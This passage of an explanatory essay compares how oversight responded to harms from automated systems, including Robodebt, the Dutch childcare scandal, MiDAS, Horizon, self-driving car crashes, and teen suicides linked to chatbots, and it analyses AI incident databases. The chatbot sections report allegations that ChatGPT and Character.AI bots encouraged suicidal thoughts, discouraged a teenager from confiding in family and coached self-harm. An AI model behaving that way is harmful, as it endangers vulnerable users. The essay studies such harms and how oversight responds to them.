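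Glenn's report of April 2017 recommended clearer letters and more help for vulnerable people, but it also described the debts as accurate based on the information the department had. This gave ministers something to cite in the scheme's defence, when the investigation should have exposed the error. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation, and that another had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

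By then the scheme was notorious. Campaigners were collecting people's stories online under the name #NotMyDebt. Newspapers had reported on families who received debt notices at Christmas, and on the suicide of Rhys Cauzzo, a young man whom debt collectors had pursued. The Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission quotes the Commission's finding that the previous government chose "to double down, to go on the attack in the media".

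In September 2019, the Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law. The scheme continued until November, and the government conceded Amato's case on 27 November. Refunds began in July 2020, five years after the first debts.

The courts also had to wait for evidence. When Murphy approved a A$112 million settlement in 2021, he saw little to suggest that ministers and senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" was more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. These supported a new claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly abused their powers. In June 2026 Beach approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million.

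### The Dutch affair: a small error costs the whole allowance

Dutch parents who claimed childcare allowance had to pay part of the cost themselves. Under what officials called the "all or nothing" approach, a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share could lose the whole year's allowance. Suppose childcare costs €10,000, the state pays 90%, and a parent can prove only €900 of her €1,000 share. Under a proportionate rule, the state would accept costs of €9,900 and reclaim €90, whereas under all or nothing it would reclaim the full €9,000.

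Two other practices made this worse, according to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives. Under the "80/20" approach, the tax office acted against whole groups of parents at once, accepting that some had obeyed the law. It also labelled parents as malicious or grossly negligent, which prevented them from repaying in instalments.

The office used a machine learning model, trained on past claims, to score new claims for risk, and these scores influenced whom it checked. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful. The parliamentary inquiry's scope excluded risk profiles, so its report cannot show how many of the victims the model had selected.

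The number of victims is disputed. DutchNews (2021) reported that the office had labelled at least 10,000 people as fraudsters, often over tiny mistakes on forms, and DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) refers to tens of thousands. But in June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven sources and internal documents, reported that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). If each received the standard €30,000, the payments came to at least €600 million. After refusing for years to count the harm, officials apparently overcounted it when they tried to make amends quickly.

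As early as 2010–11, Parliament discussed parents who had used one childcare agency, De Appelbloesem. In August 2013, officials at the social affairs ministry warned that full repayment was a harsh penalty for parents who did not know the rules. In August 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of several hundred families, but the government regarded that as an isolated case it had already resolved.

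Parents had good reason to think they were at fault, because the courts sided with the tax office until October 2019. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran one of the targeted agencies, could see the pattern because many of the agency's clients had received similar demands. Reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws pursued the story from 2018, and Renske Leijten and Pieter Omtzigt took up the parents' cause in parliament (DutchNews, *Renske Leijten*, 2020). Leijten also sat on the eight-member inquiry committee, so its report was not wholly independent of the campaign. The government resigned in January 2021.

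Publicity had also helped to cause the harm. In 2013 a television programme showed how Bulgarian gangs were obtaining Dutch allowances by fraud, and politicians demanded a tougher policy. A second parliamentary inquiry into the affair, reported in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), found that MPs and the press had created hype about fraud, according to DutchNews. This resembles the availability cascades that Kuran and Sunstein describe. A few vivid frauds led to a policy whose innocent victims remained out of public view for years.

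### MiDAS: the same mistake in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS in October 2013. By mid-2015 the system had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). One of its rules, which closely resembled Robodebt's, spread a person's wages evenly over a 13-week quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned $500 a week throughout the quarter, and so would appear to have hidden work from the agency.

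The agency sent many of its questions to online accounts that people no longer used, and the software treated a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. Some people learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refund. With penalties, the accused could owe several times the original benefit.

A state review made public in December 2016 found that 93% of the findings it examined were wrong. The former governor's critics still quote this as the error rate of the whole system. It appears, for example, in a letter by the agency's director (Dale, 2023). But the review covered cases that the computer had decided (Associated Press, 2017). In a later batch, which apparently included cases that staff had helped to decide, the agency overturned 6,872 of the 14,454 findings reviewed by May 2017, or 47.5% (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making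 progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017).

Averaged wages were the reason for 72% of those reversals, or about 4,950 cases. The US Department of Labor had disallowed averaging, and the agency dropped such cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often did not. Some of these claimants may therefore have concealed earnings that nobody could prove.

The earliest warnings are harder to date than in the other cases. Claimants and a car workers' union sued in federal court in April 2015, and Michigan's unemployment agency stopped automatic fraud findings that August, less than two years after MiDAS began. Australia had introduced the same kind of averaging that July. The Michigan agency finished reviewing its fraud findings in August 2017 and was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment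 agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

### Horizon: fifteen years of public evidence

Horizon could show money missing from a Post Office branch when none was. At Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, a postmistress's screen froze as she recorded the arrival of £8,000 in cash. She pressed the key again, and the software recorded the same delivery four times. Her accounts showed £32,000, so she appeared to be £24,000 short.

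The Post Office held postmasters liable for such shortfalls, and until 2013 it prosecuted many of them itself, using Horizon's figures as evidence. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people, and that about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation by mid-2025. Families attribute 13 suicides to the affair. The inquiry considers a connection a real possibility but has made no finding on it.

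Some employees of Fujitsu, which supplied the software, knew before its launch in 1999 that it could produce false figures. Postmasters began to complain almost at once. Many later recalled that the helpline had told them nobody else was having problems. Lawyers probably advised many of the accused to admit false accounting, because a conviction for theft would usually have meant prison. Each guilty plea made the software look more reliable. Neighbours who read about the plea in the local paper often turned on the postmaster.

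Unlike most benefit claimants, though, postmasters found one another fairly early. Much of the evidence was public long before television made it famous:

| Year | What became public | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | *Computer Weekly* tells the stories of seven postmasters, and victims form a campaign group | The Post Office denies any fault and continues to prosecute |
| 2013 | Independent accountants report faults in Horizon | The Post Office stops prosecutions based on Horizon, but the convictions stand |
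| 2019 | The High Court rules for about 555 postmasters | They receive a settlement, much of which goes on legal costs |
| 2021 | The Court of Appeal quashes 39 convictions on one day | Most other convicted postmasters still have to appeal one by one |
| 2022 | The public inquiry hears from victims | Ministers and the Post Office adjust the compensation schemes |
| 2024 | ITV broadcasts *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* from 1 to 4 January | Parliament quashes hundreds of convictions together in May |

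Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, promised the law on 10 January 2024, six days after the last episode. By then the courts had overturned fewer than 100 convictions. Such a quick response after so many years is strong evidence that the drama mattered. It revealed no major new fact about the software, so it mostly changed how much attention people paid to the harm.

Other conditions favoured a response. In December 2023, a board that advised the government on compensation had recommended overturning the convictions. An election was due within a year. The drama was shown in the first days of January, when Parliament was away and there was probably little competing news. The broadcast explains the timing better than these conditions do, but they may explain why ministers could agree to a law so quickly.

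A similar drama in 2010 might have achieved much less, because the Post Office could have answered, as it had answered *Computer Weekly*, that its figures were sound and that the courts had convicted these people. By the time the drama was broadcast, the judgments of 2019 and 2021 had discredited that answer, and the drama made people care about what judges had already established.

It may also have helped more victims to come forward. About 2,400 people had applied to the main compensation scheme by its first deadline in November 2020, while all the schemes together had 10,000 eligible claimants in 2025. But the government also introduced a fixed offer of £75,000 in 2024, which gave people another reason to apply.

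### Was visibility the missing element?

The table gives the approximate delays. The first harm in the Dutch case is hard to date, so the count starts from the earliest known warning.

| Case | First known warning | Main practice ended | Broad remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, from 2015 | 2014, before launch | 2019, after 4 years | Refunds from 2020, after 5 years |
| Dutch affair | 2010–11 | 2019, after 9 years | Compensation from 2020, after 10 years |
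| MiDAS, from 2013 | By April 2015 | 2015, after 2 years | Refunds in 2017, after 4 years |
| Horizon, from 1999 | 1999, before launch | Prosecutions in England and Wales, 2013, after 14 years | Convictions quashed in 2024, after more than 24 years |

In at least three of the cases, officials or suppliers had clear warnings years before they acted, so ignorance inside the institutions cannot explain these delays. This counts against a simple version of oversight feedback, in which those in charge correct a harm once they learn of it, but is compatible with a version in which they act only when outsiders know too. The Dutch inquiry lists fear of bad publicity among the reasons for delay, and officials who hide a problem presumably expect exposure to harm them.

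Robodebt is the best evidence that publicity alone is not enough to stop a harmful system. Its flaws were in the news for 34 months before it ended, and a named young man had died. The suicide of the postmaster Martin Griffiths in 2013 did not bring an immediate correction either. Schelling's observation about identified lives suggests that these deaths would create more pressure than they did. The limited response is more consistent with the weak results of later experiments on identified victims.

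Access to lawyers seems to have mattered more than the victims' status. Ministers could describe people on benefits as cheats and lose few votes, yet postmasters, who were often respected shopkeepers with MPs on their side, waited much longer. Murphy doubted that anyone could have brought the Robodebt class action without a law firm willing to work for no guaranteed fee. In each case, a lawyer, union or determined campaigner had to take up the cause, as Olson's and Wilson's theories predict. The cases are harder to reconcile with fire-alarm oversight, since postmasters complained for two decades about a fault they had correctly identified.

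The courts were slow, and for years the Dutch and British courts made matters worse. Part of the delay arose because judges depended on what the institutions disclosed and could not see all the evidence. The Post Office told criminal courts that Horizon was reliable, and in Australia the most damaging documents emerged only after the first settlement.

The combination of publicity and an authoritative ruling best explains when governments acted. Robodebt continued despite publicity in 2017, when there was no binding ruling against it. The department also ignored the 29 tribunal decisions, which received no publicity. In the Horizon case, courts issued strong judgments from 2019, but there was little urgency about the remaining convictions until 2024. When publicity and a ruling were both present, governments acted within months. In the Dutch case, too, the courts changed their position in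 October 2019 after more than a year of persistent reporting.

MiDAS fits this pattern less well. The agency stopped automatic findings 16 months before the 93% figure became public, so a lawsuit and federal rules may have been enough to end them. The publicity probably had more effect on the refunds, since Congressman Sander Levin responded to the figure by demanding a review of every case. The pattern is a hypothesis to be tested on other cases, because it is based on only four and the explanation was chosen after their outcomes were known.

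### The cases that never surfaced

The four cases are limited as evidence because all of them were discovered. If a system wrongly accused thousands of people and nobody connected the accusations, no inquiry has described it. Lawyers and persistent reporters appear in all four cases, but they may also have pursued many harms that never came to light. Without those failures for comparison, nobody can say how much a lawyer or a reporter improves the chances of exposure.

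The average of these delays is also unreliable. Undiscovered cases have delays that are still growing, so leaving them out makes the typical delay look too short. Errors that an agency notices and quietly fixes within weeks rarely lead to a royal commission, and leaving those out makes it look too long. The size of each bias is unknown.

The diffuse harm these four systems caused was probably also among the easier kinds to detect. Each system led to demands for money or accusations, which are hard to miss. If software ranks someone lower on a housing list, or never offers her a benefit she could have had, she may get no letter to question. All four countries also had a fairly free press and courts that could rule against the government.

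Even in a famous case, many victims don't come forward. The first Robodebt settlement used government records to identify the people owed money, and Murphy expected about 394,000 of them to receive it without having to register. The second required registration, and about 116,000 people had registered by the time Beach approved it. The two settlements had different terms, but the gap suggests that a remedy that depends on people coming forward will miss many of them.

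Checking a random sample of decisions avoids this problem because no victim has to complain. If 1% of a system's decisions are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions, but did not specify random sampling. Auditors would still need to recognise the errors. In Michigan, that often required weekly pay records which employers did not supply. Glenn examined Robodebt's rules closely without concluding that averaging was unlawful.

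## Deaths linked to self-driving cars and chatbots

The four benefit and debt systems harmed people through letters, account balances and court files. A death caused by a self-driving car, or one that follows months of conversation with a chatbot, has a date, a victim and usually a recording. If acute harm triggers oversight feedback more easily than diffuse harm, the response to these deaths should have been much faster. It mostly was, although some of the chatbot deaths took a long time to become public.

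### Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and a safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. Uber stopped its road tests the next day. A week later the governor of Arizona, who had courted the industry, suspended Uber's permission to test in the state. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter before the end of the month.

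The first public evidence was misleading. Within three days the police released dashcam footage in which Herzberg seems to appear suddenly out of the dark. The footage also showed Vasquez looking away from the road until moments before the impact, Connecticut Public (2018) reports. The Tempe police chief said the crash would have been hard for any driver to avoid.

Two months later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published a preliminary report that pointed to the software as well. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact, probably early enough to brake and avoid killing her, according to KQED. The software classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking while its software was driving. It relied on the operator to act but had not designed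 the system to alert the operator.

The board adopted its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019), 20 months after the crash. The board blamed Vasquez's inattention, but also Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's weak oversight. Prosecutors had already decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, more than five years after the crash. This legal outcome matches the experiments by Awad and colleagues, in which people blamed the machine less than the human when both had made a mistake.

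Congress did little, and a bill on self-driving cars that was already before the Senate failed at the end of 2018. Federal crash reporting rules began only in 2021.

### Cruise: the injury and the missing 20 feet

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, and Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024) reports that it dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

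Cruise told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting her. It showed officials a video the next day. According to a report by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, staff meant to play the whole recording each time but sometimes had connection problems. They never mentioned the dragging aloud, preferring to let the "video speak for itself" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). The media got an incomplete version. The firm could not interview some employees, partly because of layoffs (Stanford CIS, 2024).

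California's Department of Motor Vehicles says it did not see footage of the dragging at its meeting with Cruise. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October, according to its suspension order, a copy of which is in the state utilities commission's files (CPUC, 2023). It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

For the first 11 days after the crash, the department knew that a Cruise car had hit a pedestrian and left the permits in place. Cruise had not disclosed that the car then drove on with the person underneath it. The department suspended the permits 11 days after receiving the full video, citing both misrepresentation and unsafe cars. The suspension can't show which ground mattered more, because the fact Cruise left out was also the most important safety fact. A car that drives off with someone underneath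 it is more dangerous than one that stops.

The later responses are easier to separate:

- **To the injury.** Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how the software behaved after a collision. It also reached a settlement with the woman, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million.
- **To the incomplete account.** The state utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500 in 2024. The federal road safety regulator imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports, and Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false one.

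The penalties for the incomplete account came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. The suspension did far more damage to Cruise, which stopped driverless operations across the country within days. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

The woman's name did not become public, so public pressure over an identified victim cannot explain much of this. The department had also been losing patience with Cruise, which it had told to halve its fleet in August 2023 after a crash with a fire engine.

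### From two families to a chatbot law

A chatbot's role in a death is harder to establish than a car's. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, took his own life in February 2024 after becoming closely attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. The public heard about the chatbot that October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

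Juliana Peralta, aged 13, died in Colorado in November 2023 after months of conversations with Character.AI's chatbots, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). Her death was the earliest of the three, but her family's lawsuit was the last to become news, in September 2025. The gap between death and lawsuit was about 22 months for Peralta, eight for Setzer and four and a half for Raine. The shorter gaps for later deaths may mean that parents had learned from earlier news to look at the chat records. But the gaps may not really be shrinking, because recent deaths that take two years to surface are not yet in the count.

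The two families played a visible part in California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243. State senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued. She appeared with him at a press conference and testified at several hearings, according to his office's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*. After the Raine lawsuit, Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 1 on 10 September, and the Senate passed it 33 to 3 the next day. Raine's father and Garcia then testified before a US Senate subcommittee.

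Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October, less than a year after Garcia's lawsuit and seven weeks after the Raines'. In *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (Governor Newsom's office, 2025), he referred to "truly horrific and tragic examples of young people harmed by unregulated tech". Padilla had introduced the bill before Raine died, so Raine's death was not the reason for it. The death may have helped the bill pass, but the wide vote margins suggest the bill would probably have passed anyway.

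The final text, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. People injured by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred a user to a crisis service.

An earlier draft would have revealed more by requiring operators to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject, and to undergo regular independent audits, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The count of referrals that remained could mislead. Suppose two chatbots each talk to 1,000 suicidal users, and one recognises 900 of them while the other recognises 100. If each refers everyone it recognises, the worse chatbot will report only 100 referrals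 and may appear to have fewer users in danger.

Companies also acted after the lawsuits. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raine lawsuit. Character.AI added some safeguards when Garcia sued, but did not announce a ban on users under 18 until a year later. A federal judge let most of Garcia's case proceed in May 2025, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families. The settlement avoided a trial over whether the chatbot caused her son's death.

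### What followed in 2026

Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill on the day he signed SB 243, but promised to work on another. OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, proposed a ballot measure and then dropped it after other campaigners objected. The legislature instead passed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Padilla's office, lists among the bill's provisions risk assessments, notice to parents when a child is in imminent danger, independent audits and an incident reporting mechanism overseen by the state's attorney general.

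Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026, 17 months after Raine's death. Lecher reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026) that OpenAI supported it. A picture in Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows Raine's mother between two of the legislators at an event that day, holding his photograph.

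In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Eight more states sued on 14 October, seven with Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving them, Levy writes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three more lawsuits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

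New York's governor signed a law on 28 October that bans chatbots from using a dozen "unsafe" features with children, such as claiming to have emotions or encouraging secrecy. A policy analyst quoted in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) warned that the law could be hard to enforce because several of its categories are vague. Congress has been slower. The House passed a package of online safety bills that several senators called "toothless", and a Senate committee advanced four other proposals, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

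The deaths were only one cause of this response. Parents and state officials had campaigned against social media companies for years, and in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over harm to children. When the chatbot lawsuits began, there were already organised groups, draft bills and a legal strategy to copy. Birkland's theory of focusing events predicts a strong response under these conditions.

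### How the response times compare

The table shows how long it took someone to stop or restrict each system. The four slow cases have the same starting points as in the earlier comparison.

| Case | Clock starts | System stopped or restricted | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test cars | Herzberg's death, 2018 | Uber halts road tests | 1 day |
| Cruise robotaxis | Collision, 2023 | California suspends permits | 22 days |
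| ChatGPT | Raine's death, 2025 | OpenAI announces parental controls | 5 months |
| Character.AI | Setzer's death, 2024 | Company announces ban on under-18s | 20 months |
| MiDAS | Launch, 2013 | Automatic fraud findings end | 2 years |
| Robodebt | Launch, 2015 | Income averaging ends | 4 years |
| Dutch affair | First known warning, 2010–11 | Main practice ends | 9 years |
| Horizon | Launch, 1999 | Post Office prosecutions end | 14 years |

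Every acute case had a faster response than every diffuse one, but the comparison is only suggestive, partly because the delays have different starting points. In the slow cases, the delay runs from a launch or an early warning, while in the fast cases it runs from a particular injury or death. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes in the 18 months before Herzberg died, mostly because other drivers hit them. If Character.AI's delay were measured from Peralta's death, it would be almost two years, about the same as for MiDAS.

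Some of these actions were also harder to take than others. Uber could pause a test programme that earned nothing, and OpenAI could add controls without withdrawing ChatGPT, but Australia's government had to give up money it was counting on and admit that it had broken the law.

Who ran the system may matter even more than whether the harm was acute. Private companies ran the systems in all four acute cases, and outside officials or courts could act against them. Public bodies ran the other four systems, and the ministers who could have stopped them had often defended them in public. A fatal crash involving a government's own vehicles might also get a slow response, as the Minab school strike did. Eight famous cases, none chosen at random, are not enough to separate the effect of acute harm from that of having an independent regulator.

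### Does a vivid death misdirect oversight?

Human drivers killed about 17 pedestrians a day in the United States in 2018, and few of those deaths led to a national investigation. Critics of event-driven oversight argue that such attention goes to what is new, and that restricting a technology after one death may lead to more deaths if it is safer than what it replaces. Self-driving cars still draw national investigations over much smaller harms. In January 2026, a car run by Waymo, Google's sister company, hit a student in Santa Monica. The student reported minor injuries, and both the NTSB and the federal road safety regulator opened investigations.

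The crash data strengthen this objection. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared crashes over 56.7 million miles driven by its cars up to January 2025 with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo later reported a reduction of about 90% in serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles up to September 2025. The company has an interest in the result, but small errors in the human estimates could not explain differences this large.

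Deaths are harder to compare. Americans die on the roads at a rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, so human drivers covering 127 million miles would be expected to have about 1.5 deaths. Chance alone could easily make the count zero or three. The figures also describe only one company's cars. In 2018 Uber's cars had covered about three million miles. One death over that distance is a rate of about 33 per 100 million miles, some 30 times the human rate. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 190, which includes the human rate, so the death does not rule out that Uber's cars were as safe as human drivers.

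The attention may have delayed safer cars. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars, instead of allowing them once they are slightly safer than human drivers, could lead to hundreds of thousands of additional deaths over several decades. Most of those deaths would result from delaying mass use. A fleet that drives 100 million miles a year with half the death rate of human drivers saves about 0.6 lives a year, so pausing it for a year would cause few additional deaths unless the pause also delayed mass use.

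In these cases, regulators restricted the company involved but did not restrict its competitor, Waymo. Waymo opened a paid service in Tempe and nearby suburbs in December 2018, less than nine months after Herzberg's death, and kept operating in San Francisco after California suspended Cruise. Still, Waymo lost a large rival in Cruise, and more competition might have brought safer cars to more cities sooner.

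For chatbots the objection is harder to test, because nobody has a comparable rate. Roughly half of American teenagers say they use companion chatbots, so about half of those who die by suicide would probably be users even if chatbots had no effect. A list of deaths therefore cannot show whether the risk has risen. OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis don't measure whether ChatGPT made those users better or worse.

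In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and warns against "moral panic". She prefers parental controls and narrow safeguards for documented harms, since bans would also cut children off from useful tools. The focus on children may also have misdirected oversight. The California committee's list of cases includes a 23-year-old man who died by suicide, and most of the protections in Adam's Law would not have covered him.

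Investigators can learn from a single case even without knowing how common such cases are. The NTSB found that Uber's system "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. That fault endangered anyone who crossed outside a crosswalk, and a count of crashes would not have revealed it. Cruise recalled its whole fleet because every car had the same software as the one that dragged a woman.

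This only works if somebody can examine what the system did. The NTSB could obtain the car's data, and the Raines' lawyers had their son's conversations with the chatbot. The benefit cases show that an ordinary victim's file can be just as revealing. Comparing Deanna Amato's real fortnightly pay with Robodebt's average was enough to expose the error behind hundreds of thousands of debts.

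## What AI incident databases record and what they miss

One victim's file can reveal a fault but can't show whether a harm is becoming more common. To find out, researchers and officials often use three public databases of AI incidents, all of which rely heavily on news reports.

### How the three databases collect entries

The AI Incident Database relies on reports that people send in, mostly news articles. Human editors check each report and group those about the same event into one entry. By mid-2026 it held 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had sent 84% of the submissions, according to Mengesha and colleagues. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied the 962 incidents in the database in March 2025 and found that most contributors had submitted a single report, while a handful had submitted hundreds. The most active were current or former editors.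 One prolific contributor stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing, or when time ran out. The number of articles in an entry is therefore a poor measure of the attention the incident received.

Volunteers maintain the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository, drawing mainly on news but also taking suggestions from the public. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the repository defines an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public". Taken literally, that excludes harm that builds up slowly, although the word "controversies" in the name gives editors some room to include such harm.

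The third database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, is run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, and is largely automatic. A news service groups articles about the same event, and a language model sorts the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. The monitor processes four days of news at a time, so it can record an article published a week after the first reports as a separate incident. By mid-2026 it listed 9,218 incidents, more than six times as many as the AI Incident Database.

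Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, screened the OECD's entries for real harm and merged the three databases. The result was 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. Of these, 6,129 (68%) came only from the OECD's monitor, so most of the combined record depends on one system that automatically identifies incidents in news reports.

News outlets cover some AI risks more than others. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, classified the risks in English-language articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Social, economic and environmental risks received the most coverage, while risks from how people interact with AI, such as relying on it too much, received less. In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious uses of AI, and left-leaning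 outlets wrote most about its social, economic and environmental effects. The sample ends in the month that Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, so coverage of people's relationships with chatbots has probably grown since then.

### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

The three influences on a raw count multiply together:

recorded incidents = uses of the system × harms per use × share of harms recorded

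Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a chatbot in a year and one in 10,000 does harm. If 1% of those 1,000 harms reach a database, it will show 10 incidents. The next year people have 30 million conversations, and the company halves the rate of harm to one in 20,000, so there are 1,500 harms. A well-known lawsuit has made reporters more alert, so 2% of the harms reach the database, which shows 30 incidents. The count has tripled, although the number of harms has risen by only half and each conversation is half as likely to do harm. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the effects of usage, the rate of harm and the rate of reporting in a real case.

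### Chatbots and self-harm in 2024 and 2025

They began by asking how many conversations there are each year in which a US user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them. They count a bad reply as a harm whether or not the user was later injured.

The AI Incident Database had two entries for 2024 that fully matched this question and 12 for 2025. Both 2024 entries were about suicides. Of the 12 entries for 2025, six were about individuals, three described safety tests in which chatbots had given bad replies, and three combined many cases or described a general problem. The OECD's monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

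Since no source counts the conversations directly, the researchers built an estimate:

1. They took published figures for ChatGPT's weekly users, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and filled in the missing months along a straight line.
2. About 18% of these users were in the United States. Dividing by ChatGPT's share of traffic to the main AI chatbots gave the American users of all chatbots, about 34 million a week at the start and 243 million at the end.
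3. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying this percentage to every week and every company gave the exposure.
4. OpenAI had also published how often its models gave undesired replies in such conversations. From these figures, the researchers inferred a share of about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

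| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Matches, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 |
| Conversations at risk (estimate) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Bad replies (estimate) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Bad replies per conversation at risk | 60% | 33% | 0.55 |

The estimate suggests that chatbots did more harm in total because many more people used them, but that the risk per conversation fell by almost half. Someone who looked only at the databases would conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous.

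That conclusion depends heavily on OpenAI's announcement. The company measured undesired replies in "challenging" conversations, and chatbots presumably do better in ordinary ones, so the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably too high. The 0.15% figure dates from late 2025, and people may have confided in chatbots less often in 2024. It is also a percentage of users, and the estimate is based on each of them having one conversation a week.

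Using OpenAI's figures for every company is a bigger problem, because OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. Google, whose Gemini was the second most used chatbot, had published no comparable data by May 2026. If the other companies' chatbots had kept giving bad replies 60% of the time throughout 2025, the overall rate that year would have been roughly 43% instead of 33%, which is still a fall but a much smaller one. Character.AI, which is popular with teenagers, had far fewer users than ChatGPT, so an average across all chatbots could hide a growing risk to its users.

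Errors in the number of users affect the rate less than the totals, because the same number is used to calculate both the bad replies and the conversations at risk. The fall from 60% to 33% comes almost entirely from the shares in step 4. Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium. They ran simulations that allowed each harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. Exposure rose while the risk per conversation fell in 58.6% of simulations, both rose in 9.8%, and the direction was unclear in the remaining 31.6%.

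The yearly totals also obscure a sharp rise and an even sharper fall within 2025. On the researchers' assumptions, American users received about 31,000 bad replies a week in January 2024, roughly 150,000 in July 2025 and only 29,000 in December 2025, when there were seven times as many users as in January 2024. By the time anyone could compare the annual figures, the problem might already have been much smaller.

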